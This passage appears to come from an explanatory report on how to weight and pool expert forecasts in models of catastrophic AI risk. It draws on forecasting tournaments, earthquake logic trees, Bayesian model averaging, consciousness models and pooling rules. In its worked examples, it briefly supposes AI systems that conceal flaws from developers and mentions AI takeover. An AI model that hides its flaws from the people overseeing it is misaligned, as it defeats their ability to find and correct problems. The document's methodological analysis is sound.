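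In a second study, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters predicted how many Americans would die of Covid under each of 13 policies. The teams worked separately but ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. This agreement is encouraging, but the forecasts were too low. The combined median forecast without any new policy was 280,000 deaths for 2020, when almost 379,000 people died, and about 110,000 for 2021, when 317,000 had died by the end of September. In a survey afterward, seven of 19 participants said they had sometimes reported something other than their true beliefs, though by only 15% on average.

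The incentive to do this is much stronger when experts are divided. Suppose another panel has the same split as Ada and Ben's, with six experts at 0.9 and four at 0.1. Its median is 0.9, so if Ben knows about the split, he should report 0.9 even though he believes 0.1. If two of the six experts moved to 0.1, the median would drop to 0.1, and Ada, who believes 0.9, would have to report 0.1. The analyst couldn't infer the expert's belief from the report in either case.

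Reciprocal scoring can also make experts ignore information that only they have. Karger and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who has found an important article in a language few people read. If she thinks the other group has missed it, she will score better by leaving it out of her forecast. They suggest using large teams, because somebody else will then probably find the article. Large teams would not help with a confidential test result at an AI company, because an employee who knew the result would still score better by ignoring it.

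### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-run questions, including whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The extinction tournament*, it also rewarded participants for persuading others and for predicting intermediate events such as a small pandemic. The median superforecaster still put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion.

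The participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts reportedly also gave the lowest estimates of AI risk. Their scores could reflect good judgment in general, which would be some evidence for the low estimates. But people with typical views may also find it easier to predict typical answers, and the superforecasters who answered the extinction question outnumbered the AI experts by 88 to 29.

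The Forecasting Research Institute found no such pattern when it scored participants on events that had happened. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts had given them 24.6%. Four measures are too few to show that the experts are right about extinction, but the results make it risky to treat skill at predicting forecasters' answers as a substitute for skill at predicting AI.

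### Weights from expected disagreement

Another approach uses the gap between what an expert believes and what she expects others to believe. Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, ask each person for a probability and for a prediction of the average probability that others will give. The person's weight is

gap between the two numbers ÷ sum of everyone's gaps,

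where every gap counts as positive. If everyone starts with the same background knowledge, someone who has learned something new should move away from the view she expects others to hold. Someone with nothing to add should have a gap of zero and therefore no weight.

Martinie and colleagues compared this with a method by Palley and Soll called minimal pivoting, which changes the combined estimate instead of the weights:

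new estimate = average probability + (average probability − average prediction of others' probabilities).

Information that everyone shares affects every answer, so a simple average gives it too much influence. People also use this information to predict each other's answers, so the correction moves the average away from those predictions. According to Martinie and colleagues, Palley and Soll found that the correction beat a simple average on cost estimates and sports predictions.

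In Martinie and colleagues' experiment, 459 people each judged 100 of 500 school science statements. The researchers *extremized* the combined probabilities, moving them closer to 0 or 1 because averages tend to be too cautious, and scored them from 0 to 100. Probabilities combined using their weights scored 6.2 points higher than a simple average with the same adjustment and 3.4 points higher than minimal pivoting. Most of the improvement came from the harder statements, where only some people were likely to know the answer.

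The table applies these methods to the panel of ten. It assumes that both sides know what probability each camp gives, so they disagree only about how many experts are in each camp.

| | Ada's side overestimate their support | Ben's side overestimate their support |
|---|---|---|
| Share saying yes, as predicted by Ada's side | 85% | 60% |
| Share saying yes, as predicted by Ben's side | 60% | 20% |
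| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |
| Plain average for claim A | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Minimal pivoting | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Martinie and colleagues' weights | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| The same weights, extremized | 0.13 | 0.89 |

In the first case, Ada gives 0.9 and expects the average to be 0.78, a gap of 0.12. Ben gives 0.1 and expects 0.58, a gap of 0.48, so he gets four times Ada's weight. He gets it only because he has a more accurate idea of how many people disagree with him, not because he has learned anything she doesn't know. With extremizing, the same ten opinions about claim A can produce either 0.13 or 0.89, depending only on what the experts believe about their colleagues.

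The weights also favor experts who know that few others share their opinion. An expert who gives claim A a probability of 0.99 and expects everyone else to give it 0.1 has a gap of 0.89 between the two, whether she has seen a decisive experiment or has an eccentric theory. On school science questions, the person who disagrees with the crowd may well have learned the right answer, but there is much less reason to expect a dissenter to be right in a dispute between theories.

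### Peer ratings and written reasons

An analyst could also ask experts which peers' judgment they trust. The evidence for this is poor, since the experts in Burgman and colleagues' study were often wrong about their peers. For claim A, the experts on Ada's side will probably also consider each other more competent than those on Ben's side. Peer ratings could then turn a small majority of six to four into a large difference in weight.

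When raters score written reasons, other people can see what is being judged. Karger, Monrad and colleagues suggest having outside judges score forecasters' explanations for creativity, logical rigor and factual accuracy, mainly to discourage lazy answers. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) proposes measuring how well forecasters can predict which explanations others will find insightful. This could identify people who understand the debate, but an argument can impress most experts and still be wrong. The tournament rewarded persuasive arguments, but its two sides did not converge, which suggests that they disagreed about which arguments were good.

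Judges who score only what both sides can check will have less chance to favor their own theory. They could ask whether Ada describes the experiments correctly, whether Ben accepts her summary of his argument, and whether she names a result that would lower her estimate. The analyst has a reason to discount the answer of an expert who fails all three checks. If Ada and Ben both pass, as the participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration might well have, the ratings give no reason to prefer either theory.

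Experts' predictions of their colleagues' answers can serve as a similar check. *Whose data can we trust* uses the accuracy of such predictions to identify credible survey respondents. With a small panel of experts, showing people where their predictions were wrong would be more useful. If Ben learns that 60% of the panel accept claim A when he expected 20%, the analyst can ask him what he thinks the others have seen or misunderstood, and then let him revise his probability.

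## Putting weights on the rival positions

Ben may still reject claim A after he learns how many of his colleagues accept it. The analyst then has two theories of how AI systems acquire goals and no good way to choose between the people who hold them. She can instead put weights on the theories. She asks each expert how plausible each theory is and how likely a catastrophe would be if it were true, including for the theory that the expert rejects. Ada may agree that claim A would have a probability of only 0.1 if Ben's theory were true. In that case, they disagree only about how much weight his theory deserves.

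Experts can also divide their support this way. One who gives Ada's theory 0.6 and Ben's 0.4 ends up with a probability of 0.58 for claim A. If she reported only the 0.58, readers couldn't tell that she takes both theories seriously.

### Logic trees

Earthquake researchers have weighted rival models for decades. The designers of a nuclear plant need to know how likely the ground is to shake harder than a given level during a given period. The answer depends on models of where earthquakes start and how the shaking weakens with distance, and experts disagree about both. The analyst draws a logic tree, which splits into branches wherever there are rival models. OpenQuake's *Logic Trees*, the manual for a program that calculates earthquake hazard, defines a branch as a model or parameter value together with a weight. The weights in each set of branches add up to one.

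The analyst multiplies the weights along a path through the tree to get the path's weight. If an earthquake-source model has a weight of 0.6 and a shaking model has a weight of 0.5, the path through both has a weight of 0.3. The analyst calculates the hazard for every path and takes the weighted average. Trees can get very large, since three branches at each of Carlsmith's six propositions would make 729 paths. But when one theory affects several propositions, the analyst can put the theories at the first fork and let the later probabilities depend on them, so each path describes a consistent view.

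The table applies this to three invented positions on how training shapes an AI system's goals.

| Position | Weight | Risk of catastrophe if true | Weight × risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: ordinary training gives systems the intended goals | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.0002 |
| Fixable: training leaves flaws that developers can find and correct | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.0100 |
| Hidden: training leaves flaws that systems conceal | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0900 |
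| Mean risk | | | 0.1002 |

The mean risk is 0.100, and 90% of it comes from the "hidden" position, which has less than a third of the weight. If the analyst moves 0.1 of weight from "hidden" to "fixable", the mean falls to 0.072. The change equals the weight moved times the difference between the two risks, or 0.1 × 0.28. The split between "easy" and "fixable" has little effect on the mean. Moving 0.1 from "easy" to "fixable" raises it by only 0.002, even though the risk is twenty times higher under "fixable" than under "easy".

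*Forecasting lava flows with a logic tree*, a University of South Florida page on volcanic hazards, recommends changing branches and weights in this way to decide where to spend time and resources. Here, the analyst should spend them on the "hidden" position. The risk in that row needs as much attention as the weight, because raising the risk from 0.3 to 0.6 would raise the mean to 0.19.

### How SSHAC studies set the weights

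In the 1980s, two large studies used expert judgment to estimate the earthquake hazard at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018), the experts within each study differed significantly, and so did the two studies' mean results. This mattered in practice because experts who preferred different models also disagreed about how much shaking a plant should be able to withstand. In the mid-1990s the commission, the Department of Energy and an electricity industry institute asked a seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to recommend a better procedure.

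The committee defined four levels of study, which increase in cost and complexity. A Level 3 study gives people separate jobs. Resource experts supply data and technical knowledge, while proponent experts argue for particular models. A technical integration team listens to all of them and decides on the branches and weights. The study then runs roughly as follows:

1. The integration team collects the data and holds a workshop on the most important issues.
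2. At a second workshop, proponents present the rival models, and the team questions them.
3. The team builds a logic tree in working meetings and makes preliminary hazard calculations.
4. A third workshop examines these results, including which choices affect the hazard most.
5. The team revises the tree, makes the final calculations and writes down its reasons.

A peer review panel follows the study throughout, so it can object before the team finishes. The team aims to represent the "center, body, and range" of the technically defensible interpretations. Roughly, this means the best-supported values, the spread around them, and the extremes that a competent specialist could still defend.

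Team members who have published a model must examine it as critically as its rivals. The team doesn't set the weights by counting each model's supporters, because the organizers could then change the hazard estimate by inviting different people. The panel of six experts on Ada's side and four on Ben's would give Ada's theory a weight of 0.6 only because of who accepted the invitation.

Under this procedure, Ada and Ben would both be proponents, and neither would set the weights. The hard part would be finding an integration team that understands both theories and isn't committed to either. A team of AI safety researchers might dismiss "easy" as indefensible and give it a weight of zero, and a team of skeptical machine-learning researchers might do the same to "hidden". An earthquake team can compare models of shaking with recordings of past earthquakes. An AI team would have experiments on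 current systems but would have to judge the rest mostly from arguments.

According to the NRC's guidelines, teams have used the procedure in the United States, Canada, Switzerland, South Africa, Spain and Japan. This shows that the procedure is workable and that regulators in different countries can use the results. It is much weaker evidence that the weights are accurate, because the strongest shaking happens too rarely at any one site to test them. For AI risk, the procedure's most useful feature is probably that it separates arguing for a theory from weighting it, which an analyst could copy with little effort.

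### Whether the weights are probabilities

In the three-position example, the 0.100 is a probability of catastrophe only if the weights are also probabilities. This requires the positions to be mutually exclusive (no two can be true together) and exhaustive (one of them must be true). Bommer and Scherbaum, two earthquake researchers, doubt that the branches of real logic trees meet these conditions.

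Positions on AI often fail the first condition, that they be mutually exclusive. For example, an analyst who made "ordinary development will produce aligned systems" and "vanishingly few possible systems are aligned" separate branches would force experts to choose between compatible claims. Even the views that flaws are fixable and that they are hidden overlap if systems conceal some flaws but not others. The analyst could separate these views by asking whether developers will find the dangerous flaws before deployment.

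Musson (2012), in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, defends treating the weights as probabilities. He argues that no model is true, though some are better than others, and that a weight is the probability that a model is the best of those considered. Only one model can be the best, so the branches of the logic tree are mutually exclusive. They are also exhaustive, because the comparison covers only the models on the list.

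This makes the weights proper probabilities, but it creates a problem with the risks. "Fixable" could be the best of the three positions and still be badly wrong, in which case the chance of catastrophe might be nowhere near 0.02. The weighted mean is still correct if each branch's risk is the risk given that the position is the best available, but experts will usually report the risk given that the position is true. The difference between these two risks may be small for earthquake models, which engineers have tested and refined for decades, but it could be large for theories about AI systems that don't exist yet.

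Analysts can instead treat the weights as ratings of merit. Experts can then rate two overlapping positions highly, and the analyst scales the ratings so that they add up to one. The weighted mean is then a compromise between the positions, not an estimate of the chance of a catastrophe.

Merit ratings also make the result depend on how finely the analyst divides the positions. Suppose she splits "hidden" into two versions, and the experts find each as plausible as they found the original. The scaled weights of the two versions total 0.46 instead of 0.30, so the mean rises from 0.100 to 0.146 although nobody has changed their mind. Experts who gave probabilities would have had to divide the original 0.30 between the two versions, leaving the mean unchanged.

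### A "none of these" branch

Someone might also hold that training doesn't give AI systems stable goals, which none of the three positions allows for. The analyst can add this as a fourth position, but there will always be theories nobody has thought of. A "none of these" branch makes the list exhaustive and lets experts say how likely they think it is that every named position is wrong.

An unknown theory doesn't imply any particular risk. If its branch gets a weight of 0.1 and the other weights shrink in proportion, the named positions contribute 0.090 to the mean. The unknown theory adds between 0 and 0.1, so the total is between 0.090 and 0.190. An analyst could report this range, or ask experts how often risk estimates of this type have turned out too low or too high.

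Leaving the branch out gives the same result as including it and assuming that the unknown theory carries the average risk of the named ones, in this case 0.100. That may be a reasonable guess, but the analyst should state it. The branch also helps to find mistakes in the list, because an expert who gives the branch a weight of 0.4 probably has a specific objection.

### Bayesian model averaging

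Evidence can change the weights if the positions predict different things. *Bayesian model averaging* is the standard way to calculate the change. Let P(Mₖ) be the weight of position k before the analyst sees some data D, and let P(D | Mₖ) be the chance of getting those data if the position is true. The new weight is

P(Mₖ | D) = P(D | Mₖ) × P(Mₖ) ÷ [the sum, over every position j, of P(D | Mⱼ) × P(Mⱼ)].

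The new risk estimate is the sum, over all positions, of each position's new weight times the risk if that position is true.

Suppose researchers test a current AI system and find that it conceals a flaw. The chance of this result was 0.1 if "easy" is true, 0.2 if "fixable" is true and 0.4 if "hidden" is true. Multiplying these by the old weights gives 0.02, 0.10 and 0.12, which add up to 0.24. Dividing each by 0.24 gives new weights of 0.08, 0.42 and 0.50. If the finding doesn't change the risk within each position, the mean risk rises from 0.100 to 0.158.

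Now suppose that all three positions assign this result the same probability, c. This could happen if supporters of "fixable" say that crude concealment is normal in today's systems and that developers will learn to catch it, while supporters of "easy" say that it will disappear with better training. Then the top of the formula is c × P(Mₖ), and the bottom is c, because the old weights sum to 1. The c cancels, and the new weight is P(Mₖ), the same weight the experts gave before the test. The weights still reflect only the experts' opinions, though a reader who sees "Bayesian model averaging" in a report may assume that evidence determined them.

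Jackson and colleagues suggest that using several AI risk models with different structures may be more defensible than using one, and compare this to Bayesian model averaging in climate science and epidemiology. They note that in weather forecasting, Bayesian model averaging has produced calibrated probabilities and narrower ranges than the unadjusted collection of models. But weather forecasters can check their models against new weather every day. Jackson and colleagues leave open how to combine models of catastrophic AI risk.

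More data may not solve the problem of a bad list either. As data accumulate, Bayesian model averaging usually moves nearly all the weight to whichever model on the list fits best, even when all of them are wrong. The result can look very certain because the calculation leaves out the right answer.

### Thirteen stances on consciousness

The Digital Consciousness Model applies position weights to the question of whether AI systems are conscious, in the sense of having subjective experience. This dispute is at least as deep as the one about alignment. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) divides the debate into 13 "stances". Some are scientific theories, such as global workspace theory, on which a system is conscious if it makes selected information widely available to its specialized parts. Others are informal, such as the view that a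 system is probably conscious if talking to it feels like talking to a person.

The team asked experts for the probability that a system has each of 206 indicators, such as being made of carbon-based molecules, keeping a separate representation of itself or doing well on a test of visual puzzles. It did not ask them directly whether the system is conscious. The indicators are evidence about 20 broader features, such as intelligence and biological similarity. For each stance, the team itself decided how strongly those features count for or against consciousness, after reading the literature and consulting specialists. It translated verbal grades into numbers, so a feature with "strong support" starts out eight times as likely in a conscious system as in one that isn't.

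Every system started with a one-in-six probability of being conscious. For each stance, the team then ran the model hundreds of times, randomly setting indicators as present or absent according to the experts' probabilities. Sixteen experts answered the questions about 2024 large language models (LLMs), though ten of them answered only in part. Two experts answered the questions about chickens, and the team supplied its own answers for humans and for ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that followed fixed scripts.

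To weight the stances, the team asked 13 consciousness experts to read a description of each one and rate its plausibility from 0 to 10. It averaged the ratings and scaled them to add up to one. The table shows the median results.

| System | Lowest stance | Highest stance | All stances, equal weights | All stances, expert weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 LLMs | 0.02 (biological analogy; field mechanisms) | 0.57 (cognitive complexity) | 0.08 | 0.08 |
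| Chickens | 0.2 (higher-order thought) | 0.82 (embodied agency) | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Humans | 0.6 (pure recurrent processing) | 0.96 (biological analogy) | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| ELIZA | Not reported | 0.03 (pure recurrent processing) | 0.006 | 0.006 |

For the LLMs, four stances ended above one in six and nine below. The team doesn't endorse the 8% figure, because it depends heavily on the starting probability. It is more confident in comparisons, such as the finding that the evidence against consciousness is much weaker for 2024 LLMs than for ELIZA.

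Shiller and colleagues note that the experts' weights gave much the same results as equal weights, which they attribute to the diversity of the experts' opinions. Differences between the experts largely averaged out. For example, three experts rated the biological analogy stance 9 out of 10 and two rated it 0, but its average was 5.5. Most other averages were also between 3 and 6, so no stance got more than about 11% of the weight, compared with 7.7% under equal weighting. A single expert's ratings would often have produced far more uneven weights.

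The team's use of medians may also have hidden some of the effect. The 0.08 is the median of all runs across all stances, so it can stay the same when weight moves between stances on the same side of it. In the three-position example, the weighted median is 0.02 both before and after the analyst moves 0.1 of weight from "hidden" to "fixable", although the mean falls by more than a quarter. So the matching results are not good evidence that weights don't matter. Shiller and colleagues warn that significant changes to the weights would significantly change the outputs.

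The plausibility scores are closer to ratings of merit than to probabilities. One expert gave 9 to both the biological analogy and the computational analogy, which makes sense if both are useful perspectives, but two rival theories can't both be 90% likely. The scale also can't express a small probability. An expert who gives a stance a one-in-a-thousand chance has to choose between 0, which rules it out, and 1, which is a tenth of the maximum. Of the 163 ratings, 21 were zeros, and it is unclear how many of those meant "impossible".

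The choice of stances matters too. Recurrent processing appears in two versions, so equal weighting gives it twice the weight of a theory that appears once. The list also leaves out several known views, including panpsychism, which holds that consciousness is a basic feature of all matter. Shiller and colleagues considered adding an "Unknown Theory X" but didn't, because they didn't know how much weight to give it or what it would predict. They suggest that broad stances like the biological analogy can partly stand in for undiscovered theories, and that a later version could generate an unknown theory at random for each run.

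The model doesn't use Bayesian model averaging for the stances, so their weights stay fixed whatever the evidence. At least one known fact, that humans are conscious, could be used to update them. Its probability was 0.96 under the biological analogy and 0.6 under pure recurrent processing, so updating on it would multiply the first stance's weight by 1.6 relative to the second's. But Shiller and colleagues think the low scores for humans mostly reflect a shortage of good indicators for some stances, in which case the update would penalize those stances for being hard to measure.

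### Inside and outside views in the MTAIR software

MTAIR's 2023 software applies position weights directly to AI risk. Carlsmith's argument is an *inside view* because it breaks a catastrophe down into steps. An *outside view* compares the question with similar cases. Some comparisons suggest danger, such as humans displacing less intelligent species. Others, such as the poor record of past predictions of catastrophe, suggest caution about the whole argument.

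*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes a model in which users first enter probabilities for Carlsmith's propositions. They then rate two groups of outside-view considerations from 0 (implying no risk) to 1 (implying certain catastrophe). A table of weights combines these estimates. The outside view always has a weight of 1, so entering 3 for Carlsmith's model makes it count three times as much. Users can also weight individual experts' answers within Carlsmith's model and the two groups within the outside view.

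Giving more weight to the outside view can lower or raise the estimate. Suppose a user gets 5% from Carlsmith's model and 1% from the outside view. A simple weighted average is 4% if she weights the model 3 to 1 over the outside view, and 3% if she weights them equally. If the comparison with displaced species leads her to put the outside view at 20% instead, the averages are 8.75% and 12.5%.

The research fellows who tried the software in a workshop wanted more weight on the outside view than the default setting gave it, and suggested a ratio of 1:1. They pointed out that financial markets had not reacted as if transformative AI were close. They included interest rates in this argument, presumably because people who expect either a catastrophe or an economic boom have less reason to save, which would push rates up. The fellows also thought that too few people had seriously scrutinized the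 arguments for AI risk, especially those about the difficulty of alignment. They also mentioned the lack of any sign of alien civilizations, which they thought might suggest that civilizations tend to destroy themselves. But they thought it fitted poorly with AI takeover, perhaps because an AI that had taken over could still spread through space.

These are reasons to trust Carlsmith's argument less, but they don't justify 1:1 over other ratios. The points about markets and scrutiny describe the world in 2023, so anyone who relies on them now should check whether they still hold. Some experts had probably already lowered their answers to Carlsmith's questions because they distrust long abstract arguments. For those experts, giving the outside view more weight would count the same doubt twice.

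Inside and outside views aren't mutually exclusive either. Carlsmith could be right about every step, and the comparison with displaced species could also be a good one. The poor record of past predictions isn't a rival account of what AI will do, so a user who has to turn it into a number between 0 and 1 is mostly guessing. The 3 and the 1 are ratings of trust, so the software's final figure is a compromise between two ways of thinking.

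A rival model with a different structure would make a better branch. In Carlsmith's model, catastrophe requires several things to go wrong, while other researchers think survival requires several things to go right. The workshop participants thought Carlsmith's structure leaned toward optimism, but they preferred to balance it with one that leaned toward pessimism rather than replace it. The MTAIR team also wanted to compare both kinds of model in detail, though its 2023 software contained only Carlsmith's.

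## Combining weighted opinions into a probability

An analyst who has weighted her experts, or the positions they hold, still has several probabilities, but a risk model requires one. *Pooling* means combining them into one by a stated rule. The two most common rules can give very different results. The result also depends on whether she pools the experts' answers to each question or their estimates of the final risk.

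### Linear and logarithmic pooling

*Linear pooling* is a weighted average. If expert i gives a claim the probability pᵢ and has the weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to one, then

pooled probability = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

*Logarithmic pooling* uses odds, which are the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 0.9 means odds of 9. If expert i's odds are oᵢ, then

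pooled odds = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₙ^wₙ.

With equal weights, this is the geometric mean of the experts' odds. When there are more than two possible outcomes, the analyst raises each expert's probability for an outcome to the power of that expert's weight, multiplies the results, and scales the products for all the outcomes so they add up to one.

Suppose one expert puts a risk at 50% and another, with equal weight, puts it at 0.1%. The linear pool is about 25% and the logarithmic pool about 3%. If the second expert lowers his estimate to one in a million, the linear pool is still about 25%, but the logarithmic pool drops to 0.1%. If he says zero, the logarithmic pool is zero whatever the other expert thinks. Linear pooling doesn't give any expert this kind of veto, but it lets one alarmed expert keep the estimate high.

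Another advantage of linear pooling is that the result doesn't depend on how the analyst groups outcomes. If she pools the chances of a small accident and a large accident separately and then adds them, she gets the same number as she would by pooling the chance of any accident. Logarithmic pooling doesn't guarantee this.

The main argument for logarithmic pooling is that it is *externally Bayesian*, which means that the result is the same whether the experts update on shared evidence before the analyst pools their probabilities or she pools first and then updates the pooled probability. The definition applies only when the experts agree on how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

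Suppose Ada gives claim A a probability of 0.9, Ben gives it 0.1, and their opinions have equal weight. A test then produces a result that both consider three times as likely if A is true as if it is false. Ada's odds rise from 9 to 27 and Ben's from 1/9 to 1/3. The geometric mean of the new odds is 3, which is a probability of 0.75. The analyst gets the same answer if she pools before the test, because the pooled odds are then 1 and the result triples them to 3.

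With linear pooling, the result depends on whether the analyst averages or updates first. If she averages 0.9 and 0.1 and then updates, she again gets 0.75. If she instead averages Ada's and Ben's updated probabilities, 0.96 and 0.25, she gets 0.61.

The two linear answers differ because the analyst kept the weights equal after seeing the result, even though Ada had considered it more likely than Ben had. If the result had a probability of 0.6 with A true and 0.2 with A false, Ada gave it a probability of 0.56 and Ben gave it 0.24. Bayesian model averaging would therefore raise her weight to 0.7 and lower his to 0.3, making the weighted average 0.7 × 0.964 + 0.3 × 0.25, or 0.75.

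The choice of rule depends partly on what the weights mean. If a weight is the probability that an expert's theory is correct, linear pooling is appropriate and the weights should change with the evidence. If a weight is a fixed rating of how much an expert's judgment counts, logarithmic pooling is more consistent over time. This consistency is less valuable than it seems for debated assumptions, because experts with different theories often disagree about what a result means, so the analyst has no single update to apply to the pooled probability.

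### Ada and Ben's risk of catastrophe

In the original example, a catastrophe requires both claim A and claim B. Ada gives each claim a probability of 0.9, Ben gives each 0.1, and both consider the claims independent. An analyst who weights Ada and Ben equally could combine their answers in at least three ways.

| Method | Calculation | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Average each claim, then multiply | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
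| Calculate each person's risk, then average | (0.81 + 0.01) ÷ 2 | 0.41 |
| Calculate each person's risk, then take the geometric mean of the odds | √(4.26 × 0.0101) = 0.21, as odds | 0.17 |

The first two methods both use plain averages, but they differ by 0.16. This is exactly the *covariance* between the experts' answers, which measures how far people who give a high probability to A also tend to give one to B. For any two sets of answers,

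average of the products = product of the averages + covariance.

Ada is 0.4 above the average on both claims, and Ben is 0.4 below it on both. Each person's two differences multiply to 0.16, so averaging each claim separately leaves out a covariance of 0.16.

Conditional probabilities lead to the same answer. The average for A is 0.5, but if A turns out to be true, Ada's weight should rise from 0.5 to 0.9, because she gave A nine times the probability that Ben did. The pooled probability of B, supposing A is true, is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the pooled probability that both are true is 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41. In a chain like Carlsmith's, where each probability assumes that the earlier propositions are true, an analyst who averages every step with the same weights ignores that the truth of those propositions would be evidence about which experts to believe.

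With more steps, the gap gets much wider. If Ada gave 0.9 to each of Carlsmith's six propositions and Ben gave 0.1, her risk estimate would be 53% and his would be one in a million. The average of the two estimates is about 27%. Averaging their probabilities for each proposition before multiplying gives 1.6%, and taking the geometric mean of the odds of their two estimates gives 0.1%.

An analyst can choose between 0.25 and 0.41 by asking whether she should trust Ada more about B after learning that Ada was right about A. If both of Ada's answers follow from one theory of how AI systems acquire goals, she should, and 0.41 is the better estimate. If A is about training and B is about how quickly governments react, Ada could easily be right about one and wrong about the other. The covariance would then reflect only that these two people happened to disagree in the same direction twice, and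 0.25 would be more reasonable.

The 0.17 is harder to defend, because it depends on how the analyst lists the outcomes. She got it by pooling two outcomes, catastrophe and no catastrophe, but she could instead pool four: both claims true, only A true, only B true, and neither true. Ada gives these 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01, and Ben gives the same numbers in reverse order. The geometric mean is 0.09 for every outcome, and scaling these to sum to 1 gives each outcome 0.25. The risk is then 0.25 instead of 0.17, even though the experts, weights and pooling rule are the same.

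SaferAI uses a single expert's answers throughout each run of its model. This corresponds to the 0.41 method, and it seems the best default when experts hold whole theories.

### Weights that differ by claim

Keeping each expert's answers together has a cost, because it gives Ada the same weight on everything. Suppose she studies how training shapes AI systems, while Ben studies how organizations detect and fix faults. The analyst might want to give Ada a weight of 0.8 on A and 0.2 on B, and Ben the reverse. The pooled probabilities are then

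A: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

B: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

and the risk, if the claims are independent, is 0.74 × 0.26, or 0.19. No single weight per person can give both 0.74 and 0.26. If Ada's weight is w on both claims, each pooled probability is 0.1 + 0.8w, so A and B always come out equal.

The 0.19 rests on the assumption that who is right about A has no bearing on who is right about B. If the same expert is right about both as often as these weights allow, Ada is right about both with probability 0.2, Ben is with probability 0.2, and each is right about only their own subject with probability 0.6. The risk is then 0.2 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09, or 0.22. With these weights, the order of operations matters much less than it did when the experts counted equally.

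Hill's *Confidence, aggregation and decision* (2026) develops a general method for cases where expertise varies by issue. In his example, a central bank committee is considering an interest rate rise. Laura specializes in the labor market and Ray in real estate. The committee wants to know whether the rise would have only a limited effect on both sectors.

| Chance of only a limited effect on | Laura's answer | Ray's answer | Linear pool, equal weights | Hill's rule, 3 to 1 in favor of the specialist |
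|---|---|---|---|---|
| The labor market | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Real estate | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Both sectors | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.4 |

Linear pooling gives 0.09 for both sectors together whatever the weights, because Laura and Ray agree on that number. But they agree only because two large disagreements cancel out. Laura is pessimistic about real estate and Ray about labor, which in each case is the sector they know less about. Economists call this *spurious unanimity*. The 0.09 is the sum of the product of the averages, 0.25, and the covariance, −0.16.

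In 1981 Bordley and Wolff suggested using different weights for different events. Hill notes that such rules turned out not to be well defined. In his example, giving the specialist in each sector a weight of 0.75 and the other expert 0.25 produces a probability of 0.7 for each sector, while any weights produce 0.09 for both together. Two events that each have a 70% chance must happen together at least 40% of the time, so these three probabilities can't all be right.

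Hill's solution starts by representing each expert's confidence as a series of nested sets of probability distributions. The smallest set contains only the expert's best guess, and larger sets represent weaker claims that the expert holds with more confidence. For example, Laura's best guess for labor may be 0.9, but she might be much more confident that the probability is above 0.7.

To find a group view, each expert sets aside their least confident judgments until the remaining ones are compatible. Many such compromises are possible. In the version of the method that Hill uses for pooling, the group's best guess is the distribution p with the smallest value of

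the sum, over every expert i and issue j, of wᵢⱼ × (distance between p and expert i's best guess on issue j).

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight of expert i on issue j. The search covers only consistent distributions, so the result can't contain impossible combinations like 0.7 for each sector and 0.09 for both together. If the committee has little confidence in the members' answers about both sectors together, the joint probability rises to 0.4, the lowest value consistent with the other two. If it has great confidence in those answers, the joint probability stays at 0.09 and the probability for each sector falls to about 0.55.

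Hill also shows that the familiar linear and logarithmic pooling rules are special cases of his method, in which an expert's confidence is the same on every issue. Measuring distance by squared differences leads to linear pooling, and measuring it by relative entropy leads to logarithmic pooling. An analyst who uses either rule therefore implicitly assumes that each expert knows every subject equally well. Hill points out that this is often false even when the "experts" are computer models. One climate model may represent clouds in more detail, while another represents plants and soils more accurately.

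His method's result still depends on the analyst's choices. If she specifies that Ada and Ben both consider A and B independent, the method gives probabilities of 0.74 and 0.26 and a risk of 0.19, as above. If she instead enters their estimates of the joint risk (0.81 and 0.01) as a third issue with very little weight, it gives a risk of 0.26. The method also needs a weight for every expert on every issue, so ten experts and six propositions would require 60 weights. Scores on seed questions could supply some of these, but each subject would need its own set of questions. Hill's proofs and examples show that the method is consistent, but not that it forecasts better.

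Two or three weights per expert are probably enough, because finer distinctions would mostly be guesswork. An analyst could use one weight for how AI systems learn, one for how companies and governments behave, and one for the technical means of attack.

### Turning confidence into amounts of evidence

An expert's confidence can also determine the weight directly. The usual tool is the *beta distribution*, a second-order distribution with two numbers, a and b, which are roughly like counts of past cases in which the event did and did not happen. The mean is a ÷ (a + b), and a + b measures how much evidence supports it.

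Suppose two experts estimate how often AI systems of a certain type leak customer data. The first expert's view is Beta(1, 9), as if she had seen one system leak and nine not leak. The second expert's is Beta(40, 60). Their means are 0.1 and 0.4, which average to 0.25. If the analyst adds the counts instead, she gets Beta(41, 69), with a mean of 41 ÷ 110, or about 0.37. This mean is a linear pool in which the second expert has ten times the first's weight because he has ten times the evidence.

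The analyst doesn't have to ask experts for such counts, which few people could give. She can ask how far one more case would move their estimate. If an expert's probability is p and one more leak would raise it to q, the total is

a + b = (1 − q) ÷ (q − p).

By this formula, someone who would go from 0.10 to 0.18 has a total of about ten, and someone who would go only to 0.11 has a total of 89, though small rounding errors change the 89 a great deal.

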